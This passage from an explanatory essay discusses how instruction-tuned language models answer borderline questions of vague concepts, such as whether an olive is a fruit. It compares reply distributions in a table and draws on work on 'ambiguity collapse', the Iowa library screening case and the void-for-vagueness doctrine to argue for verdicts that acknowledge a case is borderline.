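| Identifies borderline cases | "Yes" | "Borderline" | "No" | 0 bits | That it is borderline |
| Answers at random | 50% yes | 50% yes | 50% yes | 1 bit | Nothing |
| Calls everything borderline | "Borderline" | "Borderline" | "Borderline" | 0 bits | Nothing |
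| Matches people | 95% yes | 60% yes | 10% yes | 0.97 bits | Yes or no, with no sign of doubt |
| Sharpened | 99.9% yes | 99% yes | 1% yes | 0.08 bits | Almost always yes, with no sign of doubt |

The first model's replies indicate the vagueness even though they have no spread, whereas the random model's replies have the maximum spread and don't indicate it. A single reply from the model that matches people doesn't indicate it either. A user could discover the doubt by asking repeatedly, since two replies would differ 48% of the time for the olive and about 10% of the time for the plum, but few users would do this.

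When instruction tuning concentrates a model's probability on one answer, someone who reads only one reply may lose little information about vagueness. Researchers who can see the probabilities, or who sample many replies to simulate a population, lose much more.

### Whether a tuned model should give a verdict

People often need a decision even when the rule is vague. A librarian, for example, has to shelve a book or remove it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. If Wright's view is correct, choosing one is compatible with understanding the concept. A consistent verdict also has an advantage over reproducing people's split by random sampling, because with sampling one librarian might be told to keep a book that another is told to remove.

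Gur-Arieh and colleagues nevertheless argue that a bare verdict can hide the fact that a case is borderline, which users need to know. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider the Bible a classic borderline case, since some passages allude to such acts. A yes or no would hide that, whereas a short explanation of the reasons for each answer would help the district decide for itself. They call this effect "loss of residuals", meaning that cases which don't fit neatly into a category are no longer visible.

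People also give overconfident verdicts, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does so. Many people put their questions to the same model, so its choices spread widely. Users tend to treat its reply as final, whereas they might argue with another person. And a model's decision usually has no identifiable author or route for appeal, unlike that of a court or medical body.

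Whether a verdict was optional can have legal consequences. Dong and colleagues cite the American "void-for-vagueness" doctrine, under which a criminal law may be invalid if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning. A model that confidently applied such a law to every case would hide the evidence that the law was too vague.

A model can give a verdict on a borderline case while acknowledging that the verdict is optional. Wright distinguishes holding an opinion from being in a position to claim knowledge. Someone can judge that a borderline patch is red while allowing that a person who disagrees might be right. A model could similarly reply, "I'd call an olive a fruit, but you could reasonably say it isn't." Even if it gave this answer every time, with no spread across its replies, the user would still learn that the case is open.

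Supervaluationists would object to the verdict in that reply, and epistemicists would object to the suggestion that there is no hidden fact. But both could accept a plainer warning that the olive is a borderline case. The warning is useful only if the model omits it for clear cases such as plums and carrots. Researchers could test whether tuned models make this distinction by asking them for a verdict on each item and then asking whether a competent speaker could disagree.
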